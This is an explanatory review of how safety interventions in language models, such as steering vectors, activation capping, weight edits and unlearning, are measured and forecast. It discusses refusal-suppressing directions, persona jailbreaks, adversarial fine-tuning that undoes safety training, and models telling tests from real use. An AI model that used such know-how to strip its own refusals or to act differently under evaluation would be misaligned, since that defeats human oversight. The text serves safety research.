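# Measuring and Predicting the Effect of Safety Interventions Inside Neural Networks

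## Kinds of intervention and what predicting their effect means

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than hand-written rules, and it produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, then test them by sending them prompts. Some researchers also change the network internally, by altering either the learned numbers or the numbers it computes while it runs. An intervention is a change of this kind made to alter the model's behaviour. Anyone who intervenes for safety needs to know how much the change will constrain the model, on which requests, and how much it will impair everything else the model does. Ideally they would know this before making the change, or at least before relying on it.

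### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Training sets a network's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed while the network runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from one prompt to the next.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector for each token (a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, a small network that works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write (leaving out details such as normalisation) as

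x̃ = x + Attn(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

The running vector is called the residual stream. This picture of the transformer, the standard design for language models, comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced cases in which early layers write information into a small part of the stream and later layers read it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

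Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can intervene by adding another vector. The effect is hard to predict because every later layer reads the altered stream and may amplify the change or cancel it.

### Changing activations

Let h be the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer, and let v be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of some behaviour. The simplest intervention adds v, multiplied by a steering strength α:

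h' = h + αv

Real activations are much longer, but a three-number example shows the effect. If h = (2, 1, 3), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 5, then h' = h + αv = (2, 1, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 5, 3). The dot product h·v measures how much of the direction an activation contains. Adding αv raises it from 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2 to 7, an increase of exactly α.

Removal takes out whatever amount of the direction is present:

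h' = h − (h·v)v

With the same numbers, h' = (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), and the dot product with v is now zero. The formula needs v to have length 1; with (3, 4, 0), which points the same way, it would subtract 25 times too much. Addition moves every activation by the same distance, while removal moves each one by the size of its dot product with v and leaves it unchanged if that is zero. Because the activation itself sets the distance, removal has no strength to tune.

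Capping sits between the two. It sets a floor τ and lifts only the activations that fall below it:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 4, the example activation rises to (3.2, 2.6, 3), where its dot product with v is 4. If τ is 1, nothing changes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other personas. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals by giving it a role to play. Performance on four tests of ability did not fall. These results come from the best of the many settings they tried, and they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect.

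The direction itself usually comes from examples. A difference-of-means vector subtracts the average activation on M examples without a behaviour (y⁻) from the average on N examples with it (y⁺):

v = (1/N) Σ h(y⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(y⁻)

If the two averages are (3, 4, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the v of the worked example. (Researchers can also take a direction from a trained classifier, or from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into directions meant to be interpretable.)

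Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also extracts a refusal direction, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse. A harmful request that the model answers would be grouped with the harmful instructions in the first method and with the prompts that were not refused in the second, so the two methods may not find the same direction.

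### The hypothesis behind steering

All of this assumes that a behaviour corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, the space of all the vectors a layer could produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. The hypothesis is contested, partly because some people mean that every feature a network uses is a linear direction (the strong version), while others mean only that some features are (the weak version).

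The strong version looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they use in two-digit addition in a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute because no single failure counts against it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity means something only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and set of test data. For example, researchers trained linear classifiers to read the board from a small model of the game Othello. The classifiers reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when they labelled pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent when they labelled them as "mine" or "yours". The information was linear, but researchers had first tested a different definition of the feature.

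Refusal is the safety behaviour that researchers have studied most in this way, and a single direction seems to be a good but incomplete description of it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for different types of refusal. But removing one direction built from a mixture of 11 types suppressed refusal broadly, which suggests that the types share a large component.

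### Changing weights

A steering vector works only while whoever runs the model keeps applying it. Changes to the weights travel with the model.

The most targeted interventions edit chosen weights, and researchers have developed them mainly to correct facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a fact as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as France, capital, Paris. A good edit changes only that fact, touches few weights, still works when a user rephrases the question, and preserves the model's general quality. Many methods follow a recipe called locate-then-edit, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. The editor first finds the layer, often an MLP layer, where changing the activation most effectively pushes the model toward the new answer. The editor then adjusts a block of weights W in that layer so that the incoming activation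 k produces a desired output m (roughly, Wk = m), while changing other outputs as little as possible.

Safety fine-tuning is less targeted, because nobody specifies which weights should produce the new behaviour. It continues training on examples of good answers, or on people's preferences between answers, and can change every weight slightly. The resulting model often lies in a safety basin, a region of weight space within which the model still refuses harmful requests after random changes to its weights.

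A model fine-tuned to withhold knowledge may still contain it. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider unlearning successful if the model no longer retains or shows what a chosen "forget" set of texts demonstrates, and its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. They think unlearning is better suited to deleting particular private records than to controlling dangerous abilities, because a model may rebuild a lost ability from the harmless knowledge it kept.

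### Four meanings of "effective"

The claim that an intervention works can refer to four separate properties, and success on one does not guarantee success on another.

Average strength is the mean change in the target behaviour over a set of test prompts. In safety work, the measure is often the harmful compliance rate (often called the attack success rate), which is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. For steering, average strength also depends on α, and a plot of average strength against α is a dose-response curve.

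Reliability across inputs concerns how much an intervention's effects vary around that average. Suppose an intervention raises a caution score by 2 points on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other 40. The mean change is an increase of 0.8 points, even though the model became less cautious on 40% of the prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines this problem in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering works well for some of these behaviours and poorly for others. Inputs can also shift as a whole, such as from one language to another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that capping thresholds calibrated in English for Qwen3 32B do not transfer to other languages.

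Side effects are changes in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to cause. One reason to expect them is that the directions for different behaviours can overlap. In the three-number example, suppose a second behaviour has the direction w = (0, 1, 0). This overlaps with v, so adding 5v also raises the amount of w in the activation from 1 to 5. Real side effects are common, but they are only loosely related to such overlaps. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B and scored 67 behaviours, including some safety behaviours. In 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs they tested, steering one behaviour had a significant effect on the other.

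Stronger interventions also tend to have larger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, mostly with ordinary concepts as targets. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more collateral damage. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the intended effect often persisted while the side effects grew, so checking only the target behaviour would have missed the deterioration.

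An intervention is durable if its effect survives later training. Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo state-of-the-art safety fine-tuning and unlearning, and the methods that hold up best under outside testing last for several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the several-hundred-step figure from earlier work, so it does not independently confirm it.

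### When a forecast is a forecast

A predictor is a quantity computed to forecast an intervention's effect before the full effect has been seen. Its usefulness depends on when it becomes available.

Before any intervention, a forecaster has only the unmodified model and the material for the planned change. Braun's predictors use only these, and one of them measures how closely the individual training examples agree on a direction. A forecaster can also apply the intervention, stop the model after a few tokens, and predict the effect from its activations. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and mostly harmless concepts. Once the model has written complete answers and a judge has scored them, the result is a measurement rather than a forecast, though it may help to forecast the next intervention.

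In practice, predicting an intervention's effect can involve testing some interventions first. Arditi and colleagues chose each model's refusal direction by testing many candidates on validation prompts. Ong and colleagues forecast side effects before steering, but only for directions that had already passed a test of their main effect. "Before any intervention" can therefore mean before the full-scale intervention, or before anyone looked at the outcome in question.

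The everyday reason to forecast an intervention's effect is that testing it is expensive. To map side effects, Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model and scored each on all 67 behaviours, for a total of about 8.6 million scores. Fan and colleagues built their predictor from 1.4 million steered answers. Building or checking a predictor also requires full tests, so it saves money only if its forecasts hold for interventions that nobody has tested.

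The other reason is that a full test may mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks rest on the unstated assumption that models behave the same under test as in use. Models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This does not show that the models act on that ability. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said it suspected a test too often for the results to be reliable.

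A forecast from a model's internals avoids this difficulty only in part. It does not depend on how the model acts in a staged scene, but if researchers tuned the predictor to match test results, it will reproduce any distortion in them. Activations can also differ between tests and real use. The same paper reports that all the models it examined separate the two internally, at some layers.

Researchers often score a predictor by rank correlation, written rho, which compares the order in which it ranks a set of interventions with the order of their measured effects. A rho of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. Because rho compares only order, a predictor can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. Noise in the measurements also limits how well any predictor can score. When Ong and colleagues mapped side effects twice,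 using separate sets of prompts, the rho between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model.

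## Measuring how strongly an intervention changes behaviour

Researchers need to measure a steering vector's effect to check a forecast of it, and the standard measurement is a dose-response experiment. The term comes from pharmacology. Here, the dose is the steering strength and the response is the change in the model's behaviour.

### Running the experiment

The experimenter varies only the strength, keeping the model, the vector, the layer and a set of test prompts not used to make the vector fixed. The model answers every prompt at several strengths, including zero and usually some negative values, which should push the behaviour the other way. The experimenter gives each answer one score for the target behaviour and another for coherence (whether the text is still readable and responds to the prompt). Plotting each average score against strength gives two curves.

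The coherence curve guards against mistaking a broken model for a successfully steered one, which could happen with the behaviour curve alone. Steering at high strength often produces degenerate text, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a judge model (a language model that grades answers) can misclassify such text as the target behaviour, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination.

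The strength of an intervention should also be measured relative to the activations it changes. Residual stream activations are longer in some models and layers than in others, so the same added vector may be a small change in one place and a large change in another. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. If the activations have an average length of 50, adding a vector of length 5 gives a relative strength of 0.1.

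*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens. As steering strength rises, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual tokens rises, peaks and then falls, because at very high strength a few tokens take almost all the probability. Tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier than target tokens do, so a middle range of strengths should favour the target concept while keeping the vocabulary varied. The peaks occur at different strengths for different prompts, so a strength that suits one prompt may be wrong for another. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

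### What an average leaves out

Many steering studies use two-choice questions in which only one answer shows the behaviour. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for that answer minus its raw score for the other. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line through the averages, and called its slope steerability. A steep upward slope means the vector works well, and a negative slope means it has the opposite of the intended effect.

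Here are invented logit differences for five prompts at three strengths:

| Prompt | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| E | 0 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Average | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The vector has the opposite of its intended effect on prompts D and E. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that the vector works, because the averages rise in a perfectly straight line.

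Tan and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets covering personas, sycophancy, truthfulness and behaviours linked to AI risk. For every behaviour, slopes varied widely between inputs and were negative for some. On several datasets, the intervention shifted behaviour against the intended direction for almost half of the inputs.

Part of the variation had nothing to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomised which answer carried the letter A and which carried B, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. Even so, one corrigibility dataset (on whether a model accepts correction) was easier to steer when the desired answer was B, and a dataset about self-awareness was easier when it was A. On some datasets these accidents of format explained much of the variance, but on others most of it remained unexplained. (Why some behaviours steer poorly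 is a question about the training examples, which a later section takes up.)

Changing the prompt format used to make a steering vector does not seem to make its effect reliable. A 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt. All seven produced a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely across samples and was often the opposite of the one intended.

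The simplest remedy is to report the reversals. Alongside the average effect, Braun gives the anti-steerable fraction, the share of inputs whose logit difference falls under steering. In the table it is 40 per cent at strength 1. However, this fraction ignores how far the logit difference falls. A fall from 6.0 to 5.9 counts as a reversal even though the model still picks the same answer with nearly the same confidence.

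### Potency and efficacy

A slope also combines two properties that pharmacologists distinguish. Efficacy is how large the effect can get, and potency is how small a dose produces a given share of that maximum. The difference matters when someone calibrates a vector in one setting and uses it in another, typically in chat first and then in an agent, where the model works through a task over many turns and can call tools. A common summary of how the effect changes is the gain ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same strength.

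Suppose that the effect at strength α is

E(α) = E_max × α² / (α² + m²),

where E_max is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, the strength that gives half the ceiling. The following numbers are again invented:

| Setting | Ceiling | Midpoint | Effect at 10 | Gain ratio at 10 | Effect at 40 | Gain ratio at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.50 | 10 | 0.25 | | 0.47 | |
| Agent X | 0.50 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
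| Agent Y | 0.80 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

At strength 10, both agents have a gain ratio of 1.6, but for different reasons. In agent X the vector has become more potent, so a lower strength would be enough. In agent Y its potency is unchanged but its efficacy has grown. A ratio measured at one strength can't separate a change in potency from a change in efficacy, so distinguishing the two agents requires testing at other strengths.

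In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) ran full sweeps in both settings on six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, with about 200 prompts per run. One of the two experimental arms suppressed refusal, so this was partly a test of safety behaviour. In all five runs in the gain-ratio analysis, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so whether the agent setting seemed to amplify or weaken steering depended on the strength tested. The ratio ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 10.05 down to 0.835 for one run on Qwen2.5 7B.

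The midpoints were more informative. Llama's rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent, so it needed a larger dose there, while Qwen's fell from 33.0 to 20.6. At one strength for each model, the gain ratios were 1.00 and 1.04, so comparing only those strengths would have shown little change in either model. Gemma 3 12B reached half its maximum effect in the agent at 62 per cent of the chat dose.

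Efficacy was harder to measure. The fitted ceilings in the chat and agent settings agreed to within 0.013, but Pinto does not conclude that efficacy was equal. When a vector suppresses refusal, its ceiling is the point at which no refusals are left, so a model that began by refusing 90 per cent of requests ends at the same point as one that began by refusing 50 per cent. Reaching a fitted ceiling may also require strengths at which the model no longer writes coherently.

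Pinto's evidence for shifts in both directions is weak. Llama is the only model that clearly needed a larger dose in the agent, and the confidence interval for its shift includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. Pinto also tried to forecast the shifts, using a predictor that had perfectly ranked four model families and then five. It implied that Gemma 3 12B would need a larger dose in the agent, but Gemma needed a smaller one.

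### The usable range of strengths

One of Pinto's runs shows how incoherence can corrupt a dose-response curve. Between strengths 30 and 43, the measured effect on OLMo 2 7B in the agent setting fell from 0.995 to −0.005, and the share of coherent answers fell from 23 per cent to 1 per cent. The fitted curve had its midpoint between those two strengths, which implied that the agent needed a far larger dose than chat. But the measured curves crossed the halfway level at strengths that implied the agent needed a somewhat smaller dose. Pinto excluded the run, although it would have been the largest upward shift in the study.

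Every vector therefore has a usable range of strengths, in which it changes the behaviour but leaves the model working. One theoretical reason to prefer the low end comes from an analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. As Pinto summarises it, the model's error in predicting its training text grows at first with the square of the strength. If the target effect grows in proportion to strength, doubling a low strength doubles the effect but quadruples the added error.

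Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built this trade-off into a single score. They steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards 500 concepts, mostly harmless ones such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models followed ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

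3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and counts as zero if any part is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one that is full of the concept and perfectly fluent but ignores the instruction gets nothing. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.894, with a language model writing the prompt for each concept. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, though it was tested only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. The best steering method, which uses a trained vector rather than one computed from averages, scored 0.543. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. For every method with an adjustable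 strength, increasing the strength worsened instruction-following. In the earlier layers, it eventually lowered the concept score too.

The result may understate how well sparse autoencoders can perform. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name the features, and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. That would still leave sparse autoencoders well short of prompting. AxBench also provides little direct evidence about safety. A prompt that tells a model to refuse has to withstand users who are trying to override it, unlike a prompt that gets a model to mention a bridge.

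Raj measures the usable range of intervention strengths by limiting how much ability the model may lose. The experiment covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours including refusal, sycophancy, corrigibility and survival instinct. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chooses the strength that changes the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three ability tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Raj then tests that strength, without adjusting it, on new questions.

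With a damage limit of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable strength. Of the other 24, 23 still had the intended effect on new questions, but only 9 of those also stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed both checks, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did. On new questions, the interventions kept their effect much more reliably than they stayed within the damage limit. The 1-point results may look worse than they should, because sampling error alone can be as large as the limit.

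At the strengths chosen to stay within the 3-point budget on those three tests, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell by 10.2 points on average. That average loss is hard to dismiss because it is more than three times the budget, although only 14 of the 56 individual declines were statistically clear, since each was measured on just 64 questions.

Raj's models are all about the same size, so comparing them can't show whether the range changes with scale. A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that it shrinks as models get larger. For the post, Anthropic's model Claude made a vector from the difference between activations on "owl" and "hawk", added it to Gemma 3 models of several sizes, and asked them what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The post plots the share of answers that contained the word "owl" alongside errors on five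 simple Python questions. The smaller models gave the false answer while they could still code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it.

This test was very narrow. It used the simplest kind of vector, made from a single pair of words, and tried to override a fact the model knew, which may be much harder than changing its manner or its willingness to help. It tried two further questions, on geography and the planets, only on the three smaller models. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, but says inexperience with steering may also have contributed. One commenter used a different steering method and reported no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters. Larger models can be steered in other ways, since *The Assistant Axis* changed how harmful the answers were from models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The experiment suggests only that a larger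 model may have no steering strength that works, even when a small one does, so the larger model needs its own test.

### How the scorer changes the result

Everything so far depends on how somebody scored the answers, and the common methods can disagree even about whether an intervention worked.

Multiple-choice probabilities are precise and take little compute to measure, but a steering vector can raise them without changing the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then shuffled the letters without changing the vectors. If a vector for "expected" had captured the meaning, it should have raised the probability of whichever letter now stood for that word. Mostly it still raised the probability of C. The average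 effect was 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale under the original lettering. After the shuffles, it was still 3.00 to 4.13 when measured by letter, but only −0.97 to 2.18 when measured by meaning. The pattern did not hold in every case across the four models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The effects matched the meaning on a separate set of moral judgements, and also for Qwen2.5 7B on a test of logical relations between sentences.

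Scoring a steering vector on free-form answers can reverse the conclusion drawn from multiple-choice questions. Gao and colleagues scored published vectors for Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat in both formats. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no increase in refusal when the models wrote full answers. The sycophancy vector did nothing useful on multiple choice but made the written answers clearly more sycophantic. Raj also found that refusal steering transferred poorly to written answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, these averaged 2.62 for refusal without steering, 2.25 with steering away from refusal and 2.51 with steering towards it. The vector could weaken refusal but not strengthen it, which is the opposite of what a developer who wants a safer model needs.

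Keyword matching, the oldest way to score refusals, looks for set phrases such as an apology or "I cannot". It misses refusals that are worded differently and can count an evasive answer as compliance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects cases where such errors changed the conclusion. In one, a rule-based scorer put a jailbreak's success rate at 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the models' order.

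Judge models read the whole answer, but they differ in what they count as harmful. *MUSE* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 score the same 190 conversational turns with the same instructions. GPT-4o counted 12.1 per cent as harmful compliance and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7 per cent. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges on a larger set and found an agreement of 0.232, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

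Studies disagree on how well automated judges match human raters. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge Llama Guard 3 8B matched the human consensus on 94.8 per cent of 97 answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 human-verified samples, covering various attacks and victim models, and found that they did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. A judge that performs well on one study's answers may do poorly on another's, so each study has to check its judge on its own answers.

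A judge can distort the size of an effect even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose an intervention cuts true harmful compliance from 50 to 10 per cent, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also 20 per cent of the safe ones. The measured rate will be 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60 per cent before the intervention and 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28 per cent after, so a true reduction of four fifths will be measured as a little more than half. The error rates may also differ between conditions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, all five of Llama Guard's mistakes were answers wrongly labelled as harmful compliance, and the overestimate was especially large in a control condition that added a random vector to one model.

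### Working through one safety control

For activation capping, the dose is the height of the floor and the number of layers that have one. To set the floor, *The Assistant Axis* sampled 912,000 answers, some from the model's default assistant character and others from role-play, and measured how far their activations lay along the axis that separates the two. It tested floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those measurements. The 25th gave the best balance of safety and ability, and was also close to the default assistant's average position. The paper also varied the layers and settled on 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the middle or later part of the network.

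The reduction of nearly 60 per cent in harmful answers, measured on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, is relative. Without intervention, the jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, and a 60 per cent cut would leave rates of 26 to 35 per cent. The same models gave harmful answers only 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time when they received the harmful questions without a jailbreak, so capping only partly restored their normal behaviour.

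The researchers checked their judge for these jailbreaks against a human on 200 answers, and the two agreed on 91.6 per cent. That rate alone does not show whether the judge's errors favoured the capped model. Some of the measured benefit may also be luck, because the main figure comes from the best setting they tried. They checked that setting on a few long conversations, but fixing the strength and then testing on new questions, as Raj did, would be a stronger test.

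The four ability tests on which capping did not harm performance cover instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a broader range than Raj's protected set, and it includes mathematics, where Raj's vectors unexpectedly harmed performance. But four benchmarks cover only some of what people use these models for, and changes in other safety behaviours need separate tests.

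*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* shows that English floors do not transfer to other languages. Of the 31 languages measured in Qwen3 32B, English was the only one in which the default assistant lay above the English floor. In the other 30, capping would shift the activations even during ordinary answers, and the shift would generally be largest in the languages with the least text on the web. The study did not measure how this affects the answers.

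The paper ran a dose-response experiment with ordinary steering along the same kind of axis, using a role-play jailbreak and 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1 per cent of the requests. A push of 0.75 towards the assistant character, scaled to the typical length of activations in each language, lowered this to 22.9 per cent, while a push of 0.50 the other way raised it to 57.7 per cent. When steering away from the assistant character, an axis made from the language being tested led to 2.1 percentage points more harmful help on average than the English axis. When steering strongly enough towards the assistant character, the two axes reduced harmful help by similar amounts.

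## Plotting safety across a model's weights

Researchers can also draw a kind of dose-response curve for changes to a model's weights. They pick a direction in weight space, move the weights along it in small steps, and test the model's refusals after each step. Choosing the direction is the hard part, because a model with 7 billion weights is a point in a space of 7 billion dimensions, and a plot can show only one or two dimensions at a time.

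### Taking a slice

Let θ be the full list of a model's weights, d a direction (a list of the same length), and S(θ) the harmful compliance rate of a model with those weights. A one-dimensional slice is the curve

f(α) = S(θ + αd),

where α says how far the weights have moved. At α = 0 the model is unchanged. Adding a second direction, e, gives a surface:

f(α, β) = S(θ + αd + βe).

Every point is a different model, which has to answer all the test prompts. A curve with 20 points therefore needs 20 rounds of testing, and a 20 by 20 surface needs 400.

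Researchers usually choose d in one of two ways. They can interpolate between two models by setting d = θ′ − θ, where θ′ is the second model's weights, so that α = 0 gives the first model and α = 1 gives the second. This shows how safety changes between, for example, a model and its fine-tuned version, but it requires both models. They can also choose a random direction by drawing each entry of d from a normal distribution, which requires only one model.

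Before research on language-model safety began, researchers used both kinds of slice to plot a network's loss, which is its error on training data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed that such plots can mislead if they ignore the scale of the weights. In networks built from a common type of unit, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. A step of fixed size is then smaller relative to the first layer's weights and larger relative to the second's, so the plot changes even though the network's behaviour has not. In one of their experiments on image classifiers, turning on a training setting that shrinks the weights reversed which of two solutions looked flatter, although the same solution had the lower test error both times.

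The remedy is to rescale the direction before using it. Layer normalisation (here unrelated to the network component of that name) gives each layer of d the same length as the matching layer of weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here i numbers the layers and ‖ ‖ means length. If one layer has length 100 and another has length 1, then α = 0.05 moves the first by 5 and the second by 0.05, 5 per cent in each case. Li and colleagues preferred rescaling the weights feeding each neuron separately, because this tracked test error better. When they rescaled layer by layer, they found a case in which the network with the flatter curve had the higher test error.

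### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They used these slices, with the layer-by-layer rescaling, to study refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Vicuna 7B v1.5. At each point, the altered model responded to 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and a keyword matcher scored the responses.

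In all four models, the plot showed a basin with a flat floor and steep walls. Harmful compliance stayed as low as in the original model close to the original weights, then rose sharply over a very short distance further out. The basins differed in depth and width, and Llama 2 13B Chat had a wider one than the 7B version. The flat floor was surprising because a few harmful training examples can undo a model's refusals, which had suggested that a small change to the weights in any direction would make a safe model unsafe.

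Some answers outside the basin count as harmful only because the model has broken down. In sample answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, the model at α = −0.25 solved a simple sum correctly and complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25 it refused the request but got confused by the sum. At −0.5 and 0.5 it wrote gibberish, which a keyword matcher counts as compliance because it contains no refusal. Peng and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the model stayed fluent until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. The basin also kept its shape when a judge model, Llama Guard 2, assessed the answers and when they used another set of requests. The basin's wall therefore seems real, although the outermost part of the curve mixes harmful answers with meaningless ones.

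The keyword matcher also distorted the results of an interpolation from the Llama 2 base model to its chat version. When the base model received the chat model's prompt format, it repeated the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The matcher counted this as refusal, so the base model seemed partly safe.

Ability seemed to behave differently from safety. Along one random direction, Llama 2 7B Chat's scores in algebra, history and foreign policy changed gradually, and two of the three scores peaked slightly away from the original weights. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

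Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They attribute the contrast to scoring, because the probabilities a model gives to possible answers change smoothly, whereas marking its written answers right or wrong can hide small changes. When they marked written answers from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8B Mistral model, general knowledge, mathematics and coding formed basins too. Qwen's accuracy in mathematics stayed at 84 per cent throughout the central part of the slice. Larger Qwen models also had wider basins. The 0.5B model barely had one, while the 32B model's were nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. Large models probably show a flat floor on many pass-or-fail tests, whether or not the tests concern safety.

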